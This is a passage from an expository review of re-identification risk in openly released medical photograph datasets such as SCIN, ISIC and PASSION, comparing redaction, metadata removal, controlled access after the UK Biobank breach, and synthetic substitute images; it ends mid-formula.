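# Re-identification risk in medical photographs released for machine learning: redaction, metadata removal, web checks and demographic suppression

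## Medical photographs as open training data, and how a person in one can be identified

A medical photograph dataset is a collection of labelled pictures of people's bodies that a hospital, university or company publishes for teaching or for training and testing software. Many of the open ones show skin. Medical photograph datasets are now used mainly in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers train models on thousands of labelled pictures to suggest diagnoses for new ones. The people in the pictures are patients or volunteers. Publishers withhold their names and try to remove other identifying information. Re-identification risk is the chance that someone will still attach a name to a picture. An open release makes re-identification more serious because the publisher cannot recall files that others have already copied.

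The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) contains photographs contributed by the public rather than collected in clinics. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from Google and Stanford University advertised to Americans searching on their phones for phrases such as "hives on skin". Over eight months from March 2023, the team gathered 10,408 pictures in 5,033 contributions. It asked each contributor for a close-up, an angled picture, and one from further back showing the whole affected body part. Contributors could also report their age, sex at birth, race or ethnicity, symptoms, and how long the problem had lasted. About half gave the demographic answers. Dermatologists then listed likely conditions for each case.

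Most other publishers are clinical. *DermArtifactDB*, an annotated merger of three public collections, contains 19,000 images from centres in Austria, Australia, Barcelona and elsewhere, 200 from a single Portuguese hospital and about 1,000 from a teaching atlas. These are dermoscopic images, which a doctor takes through a magnifying device held to the skin, and they show little besides a mole. Most people who download the collections build or test models. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* used more than half a dozen public skin collections for its diagnosis and segmentation tasks. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested Google's Gemini models on diagnosing SCIN cases, and *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used SCIN to compare commercial models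 with dermatologists.

Ordinary photographs carry more privacy risk than dermoscopic close-ups, but there are two reasons to release them. First, a rash is usually too large for a dermoscope, and doctors judge it by its spread, colour and location on the body, all of which patients can photograph at home. Second, ordinary photographs can fill gaps in existing collections. Ward and colleagues point out that existing dermatology datasets over-represent skin cancer and under-represent darker skin, and that clinical collections miss conditions that people have not yet taken to a doctor. In SCIN, growths of every kind make up less than 5% of cases, and 54% of the complaints had begun within the past week. A model intended for phone pictures of recent rashes needs similar pictures in its training data.

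The accompanying answers are useful too. Three dermatologists who had ten self-reported details could offer a diagnosis in 93% of cases, while a single dermatologist with only the pictures could do so in 59%. The gap overstates what the details contribute, because the number of dermatologists also changed. Still, a publisher who deletes the details to protect contributors probably makes the dataset less useful.

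### What counts as identifying someone

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has a rash on her forearm. She takes three photographs of it in her kitchen and submits them with her age, sex and race. The widest shot also shows a pharmacy bag with her name on it.

The name on the bag is a direct identifier, meaning it can identify a person by itself, as a full face or a readable fingerprint could. Her age, sex and race are quasi-identifiers. Each fits millions of people, and they help identify her only in combination, and only to somebody who already knows these facts about her. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (Clunie, Flanders and colleagues, 2023), which the US National Cancer Institute funded, makes much the same distinction but calls the second group indirect identifiers.

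This division is less clear in photographs. A table of health records has a fixed set of columns that a statistician can check one at a time. A photograph of a forearm may also show a thin scar near the wrist, the pale band left by a watch, and the pattern of the kitchen tiles, none of which anyone entered as data. *Data After Death* (Khorsandi, Mansoury and colleagues, 2026), a review of ethical questions around burn photographs, argues that scars, hands, ears and body shape can identify a person without a face, especially alongside an age, a date or the name of a hospital. The argument is plausible, but it is based on the literature rather than a measurement, and burns leave more distinctive marks than most rashes do.

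De-identification means removing or altering the information that points to a person. Someone who blacks out the pharmacy bag and replaces "34" with "30 to 39" has de-identified the record to some degree. Anonymisation is the stronger claim that the person is no longer reasonably identifiable at all. Clunie and colleagues avoid the word, partly because they consider zero residual risk impractical if not impossible. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, keep the word but require only that the likelihood of identification be insignificant in reality. The board adds that this likelihood usually grows with time, as techniques improve and more information becomes available to compare against.

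Three further terms describe what an attacker might achieve. Singling out means isolating one person's record without necessarily learning who it is. The EDPB illustrates the idea with a street camera: many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a suit is walking a dog. If the dataset holds a single woman in her thirties with a rash and a scar at the wrist, anyone can single her record out, and her name remains unknown. Linkage means establishing that two records or pictures show the same person. The woman may later visit a clinic that publishes its own photographs, and somebody could match the scar in one collection to the scar in the other. They would then know more about her, and still not her name. Re-identification, the last of the three, attaches a name or a known account to the record. (The EDPB uses "identify" more broadly, for distinguishing a person in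 a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, with or without a name.)

Linking an image to other material about the same person reveals a name only if that material includes one. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linkage from re-identification for brain scans. Its attacker compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each scan, and looks for the closest match. With the most revealing of five networks, the closest match came from the same patient more than 90% of the time in one dataset and up to 99% in another. Re-identification uses the same procedure but requires reference scans with names. These success rates came from favourable conditions, as the datasets held 150 and 69 people and every scan had at least one other scan from the same patient to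 match.

Linkage without a name can still do harm. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* that an attacker who matches a participant across databases can combine clinical and demographic records into a health history that nobody intended to publish. The merged record has more attributes than either original, so fewer people fit it. The EDPB therefore wants publishers to test linked data again.

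### Three attackers and what each must already hold

The person most likely to recognise the forearm is someone who has seen it often, such as a sister or former partner. When an acquaintance like this already knows that the woman answered the advertisement, perhaps because she mentioned it, specialists in statistical disclosure call the attempt to identify her a prosecutor attack. The acquaintance needs no software or database, because they can recognise her from their own memory of her arm and age. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that treats a table of patient data as anonymous partly because nobody who knows who is in it is likely to obtain the table. An open release cannot rely on that reasoning, because anyone, including her sister, can download it. The acquaintance could then learn whatever else the record contains, such as the dermatologist's opinion or a symptom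 she had kept to herself.

A second kind of attacker is looking for a particular person without knowing whether that person is in the dataset. This could be an investigative journalist looking into a politician, or a company with an interest in somebody's health. The attacker needs pictures of the target that show the same part of the body, or detailed knowledge of its marks. SCIN's 5,033 contributions come from a country of roughly 260 million adults, so before the attacker examines any files, the chance that a given adult is in the dataset is about 1 in 50,000. A record that fits the target well may therefore belong to a stranger, a problem the acquaintance does not have.

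Some attackers want to name as many contributors as possible, whoever they are, to sell the results or embarrass the publisher. The literature calls this kind of attack, which starts from the released record and looks for a match in the outside world, a journalist attack. It requires the most resources, because the attacker needs a register that covers a good share of the population and includes names and comparable pictures. Clunie and colleagues report that practical attempts to re-identify people against social media produced few matches, with low confidence. They also observe that social networks now capture almost everyone, if only in the background of someone else's picture. Most of the pictures on these networks that are useful for matching show faces, so a bulk attacker has many pictures to compare if a face remains in a released photograph, but few if it shows only a forearm.

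An apparent lack of motive is a weak reason to dismiss the bulk attacker. The EDPB cautions against relying on it because motives are hard to establish and can change, and because identification can happen by accident. For publicly shared collections, Clunie and colleagues say, analysts assume that an attack will take place and ask how likely it is to succeed.

### Verification and identification

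Reports on matching software usually give its success rate at verification, which means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Naming a contributor normally requires identification, which means searching a large collection for the one person who matches. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, uses the standard shorthand of 1:1 for verification and 1:N for identification. Performance at verification is a poor guide to performance at identification.

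Take a matcher that wrongly accepts 1 pair of strangers in 10,000. As a verifier it sounds excellent, being right about strangers 99.99% of the time. Now give it the forearm picture and let it search a million named pictures of other people's forearms. It makes a million comparisons, and one in 10,000 goes wrong:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 false matches.

If the woman is in the collection and the matcher finds her, she is one of about 101 candidates. If she isn't, the attacker gets about 100 candidates anyway, all wrong. (The 1 in 10,000 is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic and not a measured rate for pictures of skin.)

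The US standards institute NIST gives the general rule for face searches in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. If FMR is the false match rate for one pair and N the number of people in the collection, the chance that a search returns at least one false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FPIR stands for false positive identification rate. When FMR is much smaller than 1/N, this comes to roughly N × FMR. In the forearm example it is not small, and the chance of at least one false match is as good as 100%.

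The same arithmetic gives different results for the three attackers, assuming that each uses this matcher and, generously, that it never misses a true pair. The acquaintance compares a picture of the woman with SCIN's 10,408 images and should expect one false match alongside the real one, though age and sex will often show which is real. The hunter runs the same search and also expects one false match, but the target was probably never in the dataset. Even if the hunter's background knowledge raises the odds that the target is there from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, a match is still almost certainly a picture of a stranger. The bulk attacker compares one picture from each of the 5,033 contributions with a million named people and gets about half a million false matches and at most 5,033 true ones.

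NIST warns that a significant minority of search algorithms don't follow the formula, and that some hold false positives steady however large the collection gets. Matchers also produce scores, so an attacker can look at the best of the 101 candidates first. That helps less as the collection grows, because a larger collection contains closer lookalikes. In earlier face-recognition tests, reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell steadily with the logarithm of collection size, for collections of 1,000 to 64,000 people. Filtering by age and sex leaves fewer people to consider, but it can leave the strangers whom the software is most likely to confuse with the target.

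Large searches can work when the trait is distinctive enough. In results that NIST updated in May 2026, one iris-recognition system searched 500,000 people using images of both eyes. It missed the right person about 0.5% of the time and raised a false alarm in 1% of searches. By the formula above, this is a false match rate of about 1 in 50 million per pair, about 5,000 times lower than the forearm matcher's. But those images came from cameras built to record irises, and the people searched for were enrolled under their own identities, while a phone picture of a rash has neither advantage.

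A high verification score therefore does not mean that a patient can be named. But a list of 100 candidates gives the patient on it little protection, because an attacker who knows her town or employer can quickly narrow it. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such gathering and comparing of information easier.

Publishers use four technical safeguards against these attackers, and SCIN's team used all of them. Redaction covers or crops out faces, tattoos and printed text, which makes it harder for an acquaintance to recognise someone and leaves the bulk attacker without a face to search with. Metadata removal deletes the time, device and location that a phone writes into a picture file. It is aimed mainly at the bulk attacker, who could otherwise sort thousands of files by place without recognising anybody. A reverse web search before release finds pictures that are already online so that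 the publisher can leave them out, because a copy on a page with a name on it would let the hunter and the bulk attacker match the picture to that name. Small-cell suppression hides or merges combinations of age, sex and race that too few contributors share (fewer than ten in SCIN's case), so that an acquaintance or a hunter who knows those facts about someone cannot use them to single out one record.

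## The case for open release behind several safeguards

Publishers who release medical photographs openly argue that the pictures do enough good to justify a small risk of re-identification, that contributors accepted the risk, and that no single safeguard needs to be perfect because an attacker has to get past several obstacles. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, make the broadest case, covering health data of every kind. They accept that the risk will never be zero, but think patients lose more if publishers hold data back, because better diagnostic software will then come later and will suit people in rich countries best.

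### What the missing pictures cost

Public collections of skin images underrepresent dark skin and children. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, pooled 1.1 million images from 29 public datasets and compared the people in them with dermatology patients worldwide. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it burns and tans. The two darkest types make up 5.8% of the images and 43.8% of the worldwide baseline. Children make up 3.0% of the images and 31.2% of the baseline. Few images came with a skin type, so the team trained a model to estimate it for nearly all the rest, and the 5.8% is mostly the model's estimate. On the attributes of 150 test cases, though, five dermatologists agreed with the model more than they agreed with one another. The baseline share of the two darkest types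 is also more than seven times their share of the images, so small errors in the estimate would not close the gap.

Adding more pictures of the usual kind does little about this. Gröger and colleagues measured how far each year's new images lay from older ones in an embedding space, and compared that with the distance for old images redrawn at random. Recent additions lay barely farther away than the redrawn images. The range of diseases shown on fair skin is still growing, while the range shown on dark skin has stayed close to zero. The argument from diversity therefore supports releasing pictures of people and conditions that existing collections miss much more than it supports releasing another batch of moles on pale skin.

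SCIN supplies one of the missing kinds of image, since 89% of the contributions that dermatologists could diagnose showed allergic, infectious or inflammatory conditions. It does less to supply images of dark skin. Ward and colleagues report that under 1.5% of contributors fall in the three darkest shades of the ten-shade Monk scale, and that African American, Hispanic and Asian contributors are underrepresented relative to the US population. The team also excluded children.

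Many African countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people. For *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania took phone pictures of 1,653 patients, many of them children, and the team put 4,901 images online. The team hopes that software trained on such pictures can support remote diagnosis.

Open collections also let outsiders test a model. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), a Yale team ran AI models on SCIN, two other public collections and its own hospital's cases. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Google's researchers pointed readers to SCIN as a substitute because agreements with their sources prevented them from publishing the photographs behind the paper's diagnostic model.

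### The record of known cases

Seastedt and colleagues also looked for actual cases of people being re-identified from open health data. They searched the medical literature and found 65 articles, with few reports of such cases. They then searched more than 10,000 US media outlets for the five years to September 2021 and found 186 stories on re-identification. Of these, 143 discussed it in the abstract, 20 covered research and 23 concerned an actual case. None of the cases involved health data. The team suggests that criminals have better targets, because a hospital server holds names, addresses and social security numbers, which help a thief borrow money, while an open dataset generally holds none of them.

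This is fair evidence that nobody has re-identified patients in bulk, because somebody who named thousands of them would probably have made the news. It is weak evidence about recognition by acquaintances, since a sister who recognises a forearm has no reason to tell the press. The literature search also excluded articles containing the words "camera", "video" or "visual" to weed out work on security cameras, which would also have removed much of the research on recognising people in pictures.

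The comparison with hacked hospitals has a similar weakness. The team took its breach figures from a register of breaches affecting 500 or more patients, which US law requires healthcare organisations to report. De-identified data fall outside the privacy rule, so if somebody put a name to an open photograph, there would be no reason to record it in the register, however often this happened.

The team's main example of a successful open database is MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that researchers have used in thousands of papers. Users must accept a data use agreement to get access, so MIMIC is better evidence for conditional sharing than for free download, though SCIN's licence also imposes some conditions.

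### SCIN from advertisement to download

Ward and colleagues used Google's advertising tools to expand a list of 100 skin, hair and nail conditions into the 3,000 search phrases that could bring up the advertisement. Fewer than 10% of the people searching for any given phrase saw it. This happens to give contributors some privacy, because someone who knows that a colleague looked up a rash cannot infer that she took part. About 657,000 people saw an advertisement, 90,445 clicked on it, and 5,749 completed a submission.

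Clicking the advertisement led to a web page and an online consent form that an ethics board had approved. Contributors recorded their consent with a Google account, and Google told them it would automatically separate the account from the pictures. The team explained the open release in the advertisement, on the landing page, in an FAQ and in the consent form. It warned contributors that someone might re-identify them, and advised them not to upload pictures with identifying features or post the same pictures on social media or other sites. Google also told them that companies might use the images commercially.

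The strongest part of the consent argument is that the contributors were adults who volunteered for this one purpose after reading a warning. They accepted a risk that nobody could quantify, and Google told them it could not find and delete their pictures later.

After upload, an outside team of trained staff covered anything that could identify the contributor, such as part of a face, a tattoo or a landmark in the background, and every picture was then checked again. The researchers also used character-recognition software to find and mask printed text in a partly automated process. This step guards against a mistake that Google nearly made. Seastedt and colleagues report that the company cancelled the release of a chest X-ray collection after discovering patient data still embedded in some of the images.

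The staff deleted pictures in which the redaction had hidden the skin condition. Many of the remaining redactions are easy to see, and their straight edges raised the automatic sharpness scores that the team used to judge image quality.

The team next removed the phone's metadata, known as EXIF, and ran the reverse web search for near-identical copies. It compared submissions with one another to find duplicates. Further software looked for pictures that might show a child or contain pornography, while trying to keep those that were plainly medical. The counts run as follows:

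5,749 submissions − 118 spam or irrelevant − 267 duplicates − 331 removed for image safety = 5,033 contributions

These contain 10,408 pictures, so about seven in eight submissions were made public. The counts add up exactly, with no separate entry for pictures found by the reverse web search. Either the search caught nothing or the pictures it caught are counted under another heading, so readers can't tell from the counts what that safeguard achieved.

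*Creating an Empirical Dermatology Dataset Through Crowdsourcing With Web Search Advertisements* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in JAMA Network Open, matches its preprint on the main figures. Both report 5,749 submissions, of which 5,631 were genuine (97.9% in the journal version, "over 97.5%" in the preprint). The journal version reports 1,732 women among the 2,596 contributors who gave their sex. The preprint reports 1,724 women and misprints the total, but the share is about two thirds in both. The journal version also specifies that the 54% with complaints less than a week old are a share of the 4,019 contributions that included a duration.

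In Google's announcement, *SCIN*, Rao (2024) wrote that 30% of the complaints had begun less than a day before the picture, but the preprint's figure is nearly 2%. The lower figure weakens the claim that SCIN captures the first hours of a rash. The claim that it captures the first week stands, because in all three accounts more than half of the complaints had begun within a week of the picture.

In the answers that accompany the pictures, the team replaced exact ages with 10-year bands. Combinations that applied to fewer than 10 people became "unknown" or went into a larger group. Google also told contributors that it would not release the dataset until it had many contributions, so that the dataset would include several people with similar demographics and skin conditions. On the same page, it encouraged people with rare conditions or from under-represented groups to take part because their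 pictures would be especially useful, though these people are also the hardest to hide in a large dataset.

The last safeguard applies after the download. The SCIN Data Use License forbids users to try to re-identify contributors.

### How imperfect steps add up

A rough calculation with invented rates shows why several imperfect safeguards can work well together. Suppose 1 in 20 of the 10,408 pictures, or about 520, arrives with something in it that could identify the contributor. If the first reviewer misses 10% of these, 52 remain, and if the second reviewer misses 10% of those, about 5 reach the public. To identify a contributor from one of the 5, someone would still need a reason to look, a way to link the detail to a name, and a willingness to break the licence.

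The result depends heavily on whether the two reviewers miss different things. A name reflected in a bathroom mirror is hard for anybody to notice. If the second reviewer misses half, rather than a tenth, of what the first one missed, 26 pictures get through.

The safeguards also overlap only in part. In the earlier example, the advice to contributors, the first reviewer, the text software and the second check could each keep the name on the pharmacy bag from being published. Covering the name would still leave the time and place in the file's EXIF metadata, which has to be deleted separately. The scar near the woman's wrist may get through every step if the reviewers do not think of it as identifying. The acquaintance needs only one clue to identify her, and the total number of safeguards overstates the protection against any single clue.

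### What other publishers do with identifying marks

Older collections handled identifying marks by discarding the whole image. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, assembled 10,015 images of pigmented spots from clinics in Vienna and Queensland. In a final review by eye, they excluded any that showed clothing, jewellery or a tattoo. They had already discarded the ordinary photographs in the clinics' archives, including overviews of larger areas of the body. A neural network identified these with nearly 99% accuracy, and the team removed the rest by hand. They did this because they wanted only dermoscopic images, but it probably protected patients more than the final review did.

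Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021), in *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, also excluded pictures with jewellery or tattoos. Their dataset, the 2020 release of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), contains 33,126 dermoscopic images of 2,056 patients. It gives approximate age, sex and body site, and a patient number that links each patient's pictures, 16 on average. The number is useful because doctors judge a mole partly by whether it looks unlike the patient's other moles. But it also means that anyone who identifies the patient in one picture has identified them in all the others.

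The ISIC release also shows how an error in a careful process can become permanent. A clerical mistake left 425 exact duplicates in the dataset. The team kept them so that the files would match those already used in a competition, and published a list of the duplicates instead. The duplicates don't harm anyone's privacy, but an overlooked name label could have reached the public in the same way, and the competitors would already have had copies.

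An archive with tens of thousands of mole pictures loses little by excluding some. Excluding ordinary photographs is a greater loss because they are scarcer and more likely to include something identifying. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the diagnostic-model study mentioned above, used 2,500 cases from the system through which Stanford's doctors consult its dermatologists. Patients had taken the photographs in about a quarter of the cases. One member of the research team went through each case and cropped or removed any picture with a full face, birthmark, piercing or tattoo. SCIN had two rounds of review, but Ward and colleagues do not name birthmarks or piercings among the things their staff covered.

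Gottfrois and colleagues edited the African photographs by hand, cropping some and using inpainting on others. Inpainting replaces part of a picture with artificial content that blends in with its surroundings. They also kept pictures of private body parts to a minimum unless the disease was there. About 150 of their cases are on the face, where the skin that shows the eczema may also identify the child.

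Other publishers rely on different combinations of consent and anonymity. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* includes each patient's approximate age, sex, skin tone, region and family history of melanoma, under a licence that allows any use with attribution. *The SLICE-3D dataset* contains 400,000 small images of skin lesions cropped from whole-body photographs. Patients in Barcelona and Queensland gave written consent to the use of their images. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York contributed images without asking patients, under a waiver granted because the images were anonymised. SCIN's contributors, by contrast, consented to release without a promise of anonymity from Google.

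Several teams working since 2025 have avoided publishing new photographs. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset of phone pictures from routine consultations and offers it to researchers on request. *DermoGPT* (2026) used existing public collections and released only its annotations, prompts and results, so users must fetch the pictures from the original publishers. The Yale researchers had at least two people screen their hospital photographs and removed any that were flagged.

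*Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling* takes the firmest position against open release. Its researchers, who work under German data protection law, ruled out publishing any of their selfies because they believe nobody can de-identify a full face without destroying the outer areas of skin that the analysis needs. Defenders of open release can accept this, because they already require faces to be covered. But that requirement means open collections will be least representative of facial conditions such as acne and rosacea, which patients may care about most.

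### A risk that nobody has measured

Google concedes that some risk of re-identification remains. Rao wrote that "perfect image de-identification can never be guaranteed", and the page for contributors said only that a large dataset would make it less likely that anyone could single out their images. Seastedt and colleagues also concede this. They ask society to agree on an acceptable level of risk, with substantial penalties for people who try to re-identify patients, but do not propose a level.

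An agreed level of risk would be of little use without an estimate to compare with it. The teams behind SCIN, HAM10000, the 2020 ISIC release and PASSION describe what they removed, but none reports a measured residual risk or a test in which somebody tried to identify the people in the finished dataset. They did measure other kinds of error. Rotemberg and colleagues, for example, report that reviewers removed 2.7% of the images they checked because the diagnosis looked wrong.

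A team with two rounds of review could make a start from its own records. Say that the first round finds *a* identifying details and the second finds *b* that the first had missed. If each round catches the same share of whatever is there, that share is 1 − *b*/*a*, and the number still left in the pictures is about

*b*² / (*a* − *b*)

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish remain in a stretch of stream after two rounds of netting. If the first round of review found 1,000 details and the second found 50 more, about 3 would remain. If the second found 200 more, about 50 would remain. The true number would probably be higher in both cases, because details missed twice are hard to see, and the method cannot count marks that neither reviewer regards as identifying. Ward and colleagues do not report *a* or *b*.

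## The case for restricted access, and the case for substitute images

People who favour restricted access worry most about identifying marks that no reviewer would think to hide. A publisher can delete a name label without losing medical information, but a scar, a pattern of moles or the shape of a hand is part of the skin that doctors need to see. On this view, more careful editing cannot solve the problem because the picture itself identifies the patient.

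The risk of re-identification grows over time, because somebody who downloads a collection today can keep it until better matching software exists. A publisher who tests the risk on the day of release therefore probably sees it at its lowest. A hospital can open a restricted collection later but cannot recall an open one, so restriction is the easier mistake to correct.

### What software can recognise in a scan

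Most of the measurements behind this view come from scans rather than photographs. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a neural network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. They used ChestX-ray14, an open US National Institutes of Health collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. They trained the network on 800,000 pairs, half showing the same patient, and tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients who were not in the training data.

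The network reached an AUC of 0.994, meaning it would score a random same-patient pair above a random different-patient pair 99.4% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it recognised 93% of the same-patient pairs and wrongly matched 1.8% of the others. It relied mostly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, so deleting names and dates from the file would not have hindered it. New disease between two X-rays also made little difference. One version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart.

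At that rate, searching the whole collection for one named X-ray would return about 2,000 false matches. But when Packhäuser and colleagues ranked the results by similarity, the top result came from the right patient 99.6% of the time.

The X-ray study also illustrates how re-identification risk can grow after images are released. With 100,000 training pairs the AUC was only 0.861, and most of the improvement came from using eight times as many. The X-rays had not changed since their release in 2017, but the attacker's software had improved, using the open collection itself as training data.

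Retinal photographs, which show the blood vessels at the back of the eye, are at least as distinctive. Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, built a system to find misfiled pictures in medical records. They trained it on 227,004 images from the Rotterdam Study, which has followed older residents of one Dutch district since 1990. Critics had argued that earlier retinal matching software merely found near-identical pictures from the same visit, so the team kept only one picture of each region of the eye per visit and camera.

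The system then searched for each eye among pictures from earlier visits. It ranked the correct eye first in 99.7% of searches among about 4,400 eyes in Rotterdam. In two collections that it had not trained on, the figures were 97.2% among about 4,300 British eyes and 97.6% among about 8,500 American ones. In the British collection, the figure was 99.9% for the half of the pictures with better quality and 93.5% for the other half. Every search was for an eye in the collection, so these figures do not apply to the hunter, whose target is probably absent.

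Vargas Quiros and colleagues consider malicious use highly unlikely, because an attacker would need a second set of retinal images with names attached, and hospitals hold nearly all such images. They still decided to give the model only to verified users who sign a licence.

Simkó (2026), in *MirrorNet*, makes the boldest claim, that software can recover a recognisable likeness of a patient's face from a CT slice of the pelvis. He concludes that scans should be governed as biometric data, like fingerprints. His experiment cannot support this, because he did not have the faces of the 180 de-identified patients whose scans he used. He instead gave each patient a photograph of an unrelated man from a public collection, and the network learned to produce the assigned faces. He writes that it recovered skin tone well for patients it had not trained on, but a scan of a patient's pelvis contains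 no information about the skin tone of the unrelated man. He also does not compare his results with guessing an average male face, and a setting that he calls important to tune appears to be a random seed. Scans may still deserve treatment as biometric data, but the X-ray and retinal studies are much better evidence for it.

### From scans to photographs

The X-ray and retinal results show that a body part can identify someone without a face or a label, through patterns that a human reviewer would not think to cover. The same is true of photographs, but the success rates do not carry over, because radiographers position every patient in much the same way, and ribs and retinal vessels change slowly. A phone picture can show any patch of skin from any angle, and its most conspicuous feature may be a rash that is gone in two weeks.

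The training data are also harder to obtain. Both teams needed thousands of people photographed on more than one occasion, and a SCIN contribution shows one complaint at one time. The 2020 ISIC release comes closer, with an average of 16 pictures per patient, but most of its pictures show a single mole.

Photographs are riskier than retinal images in one respect. An attacker has to get named retinal images from a hospital, but named photographs are common on social media, including beach pictures that show a lot of skin.

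### How controlled access works, and what it costs

Controlled access means releasing data only to approved users, often inside a secure computing environment. UK Biobank (2026) describes one of the largest examples in a report on its own security failures. The charity holds health records, genetic data and scans from 500,000 volunteers, and it supplied the British retinal pictures.

A research institute that wants the data must have a track record in health research and must not be in a country under sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The team then submits a summary of its project, which must concern health and serve the public interest, and ethicists review it. If the charity approves, the institute signs a non-negotiable contract that normally runs for three years and forbids passing the data on. Since 2024 nearly all researchers have had to analyse the data on the charity's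 online platform instead of downloading them. Each institute files a yearly report confirming who has access and that it is following the contract, and staff compare the team's publications with the approved project.

This procedure follows the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's statistics office developed in 2003. *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) explains that the framework calls for trained people, worthwhile projects, data without direct identifiers, a secure setting, and a check on whatever leaves that setting. UK Biobank had not put the last of these in place, so researchers could take files off the platform without anyone first looking inside to make sure they held only results.

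In April 2026 three listings on a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba offered UK Biobank data for sale. One covered 500,000 people, according to *UK* (Hallam, 2026), a news report from the day the British government announced the breach. In two of the three cases, someone not registered on the project had exported the data through a registered researcher's account. The files were tables rather than images and contained no names, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them. Its own monitoring missed all three listings, and it learned of the first from an anonymous email. It also disclosed that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting data downloaded under older contracts.

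Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the breach that people need oversight for as long as they hold the data, not just vetting before they get access. Jefferson and Smith add that Britain has around 100 secure environments for health data and no mandatory standard for them, so two hospitals could protect similar photographs very differently.

The breach weakens the case for restriction, but restriction made a response possible. UK Biobank traced the listings to particular hospitals and banned them, and Alibaba removed the listings. The publisher of an open dataset has no list of users to trace a copy to, and reselling the files might not break its rules. Restriction also works best against the attackers most likely to succeed, such as relatives. A sister who would recognise the woman's forearm can download SCIN today, but she would have no research project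 to list if she had to apply for access.

This protection delays research. UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April, stopped the analyses that were running, and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. In mid-November Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, described plans to reopen in stages with stricter vetting. University of Manchester Research IT's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a December meeting, shows that the staged reopening was still under way. Meanwhile, researchers had written to the charity about missed thesis deadlines and funded projects running out of time.

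Some drawbacks of restricted access especially affect people who work with images. Imaging researchers objected when UK Biobank moved everyone to the platform, because it lacked the tools they needed, and the charity had to grant exemptions. UK Biobank would also need more than 80 full-time staff to check every outgoing file by hand. A smaller collection would need far fewer, but the dermatologists who photographed 1,653 patients in four African countries are unlikely to have staff available for this.

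The main objection to restriction is that fewer people will use the pictures and find the mistakes in them. UK Biobank accepts only researchers who belong to a recognised research organisation, which rules out an independent developer or a journalist who wants to test a company's diagnostic app. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, warned that treating every researcher as a risk would throttle the science, but thought UK Biobank had avoided this.

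Defenders of restriction can reply that tens of thousands of researchers have used UK Biobank's data, and that approved users find mistakes too. Vargas Quiros and colleagues obtained the retinal pictures through controlled access and found 23 British and 258 American images filed under the wrong eye or person. But Packhäuser and colleagues used an open collection to discover that chest X-rays can re-identify patients. A committee might well hesitate to approve a project that aims to re-identify patients, even when the purpose is to warn people.

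### Publishing a picture of nobody

Supporters of substitute images think that a publisher can show a disease without identifying the patient. The publisher would release either a synthetic image, which software generates from scratch, or a transformed one, which is a real photograph with the identifying features removed. If the substitute is good enough, neither a sister nor a bulk attacker could identify the patient, so the publisher would not need to vet users or worry about copies. Substitutes could also fill the gap that redaction leaves for acne and rosacea.

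In *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026) built a system of this kind for photographs of the outside of the eye, where the iris can identify a person. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text, on 2,000 photographs drawn at random from a collection covering 704 university students.

Fine-tuning a large model on a small set of pictures tends to make it reproduce them, so the team took two precautions. They gave the pictures only four labels, such as "female left eye", so that no label pointed to one student. They also trained the model on 100 generic eye pictures that it had generated before the fine-tuning, which made it less likely to lose the ability to generate anything but the students' eyes. The team then generated 2,000 new pictures.

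A separate program decides which of the new pictures the hospital may release. It holds an embedding of one left and one right eye from nearly every student, along with embeddings of rotated and enlarged versions. For each generated picture it measures the distance *δ* to the most similar real one. It then accepts the picture only if at least 60 real pictures lie within

1.17 × *δ*

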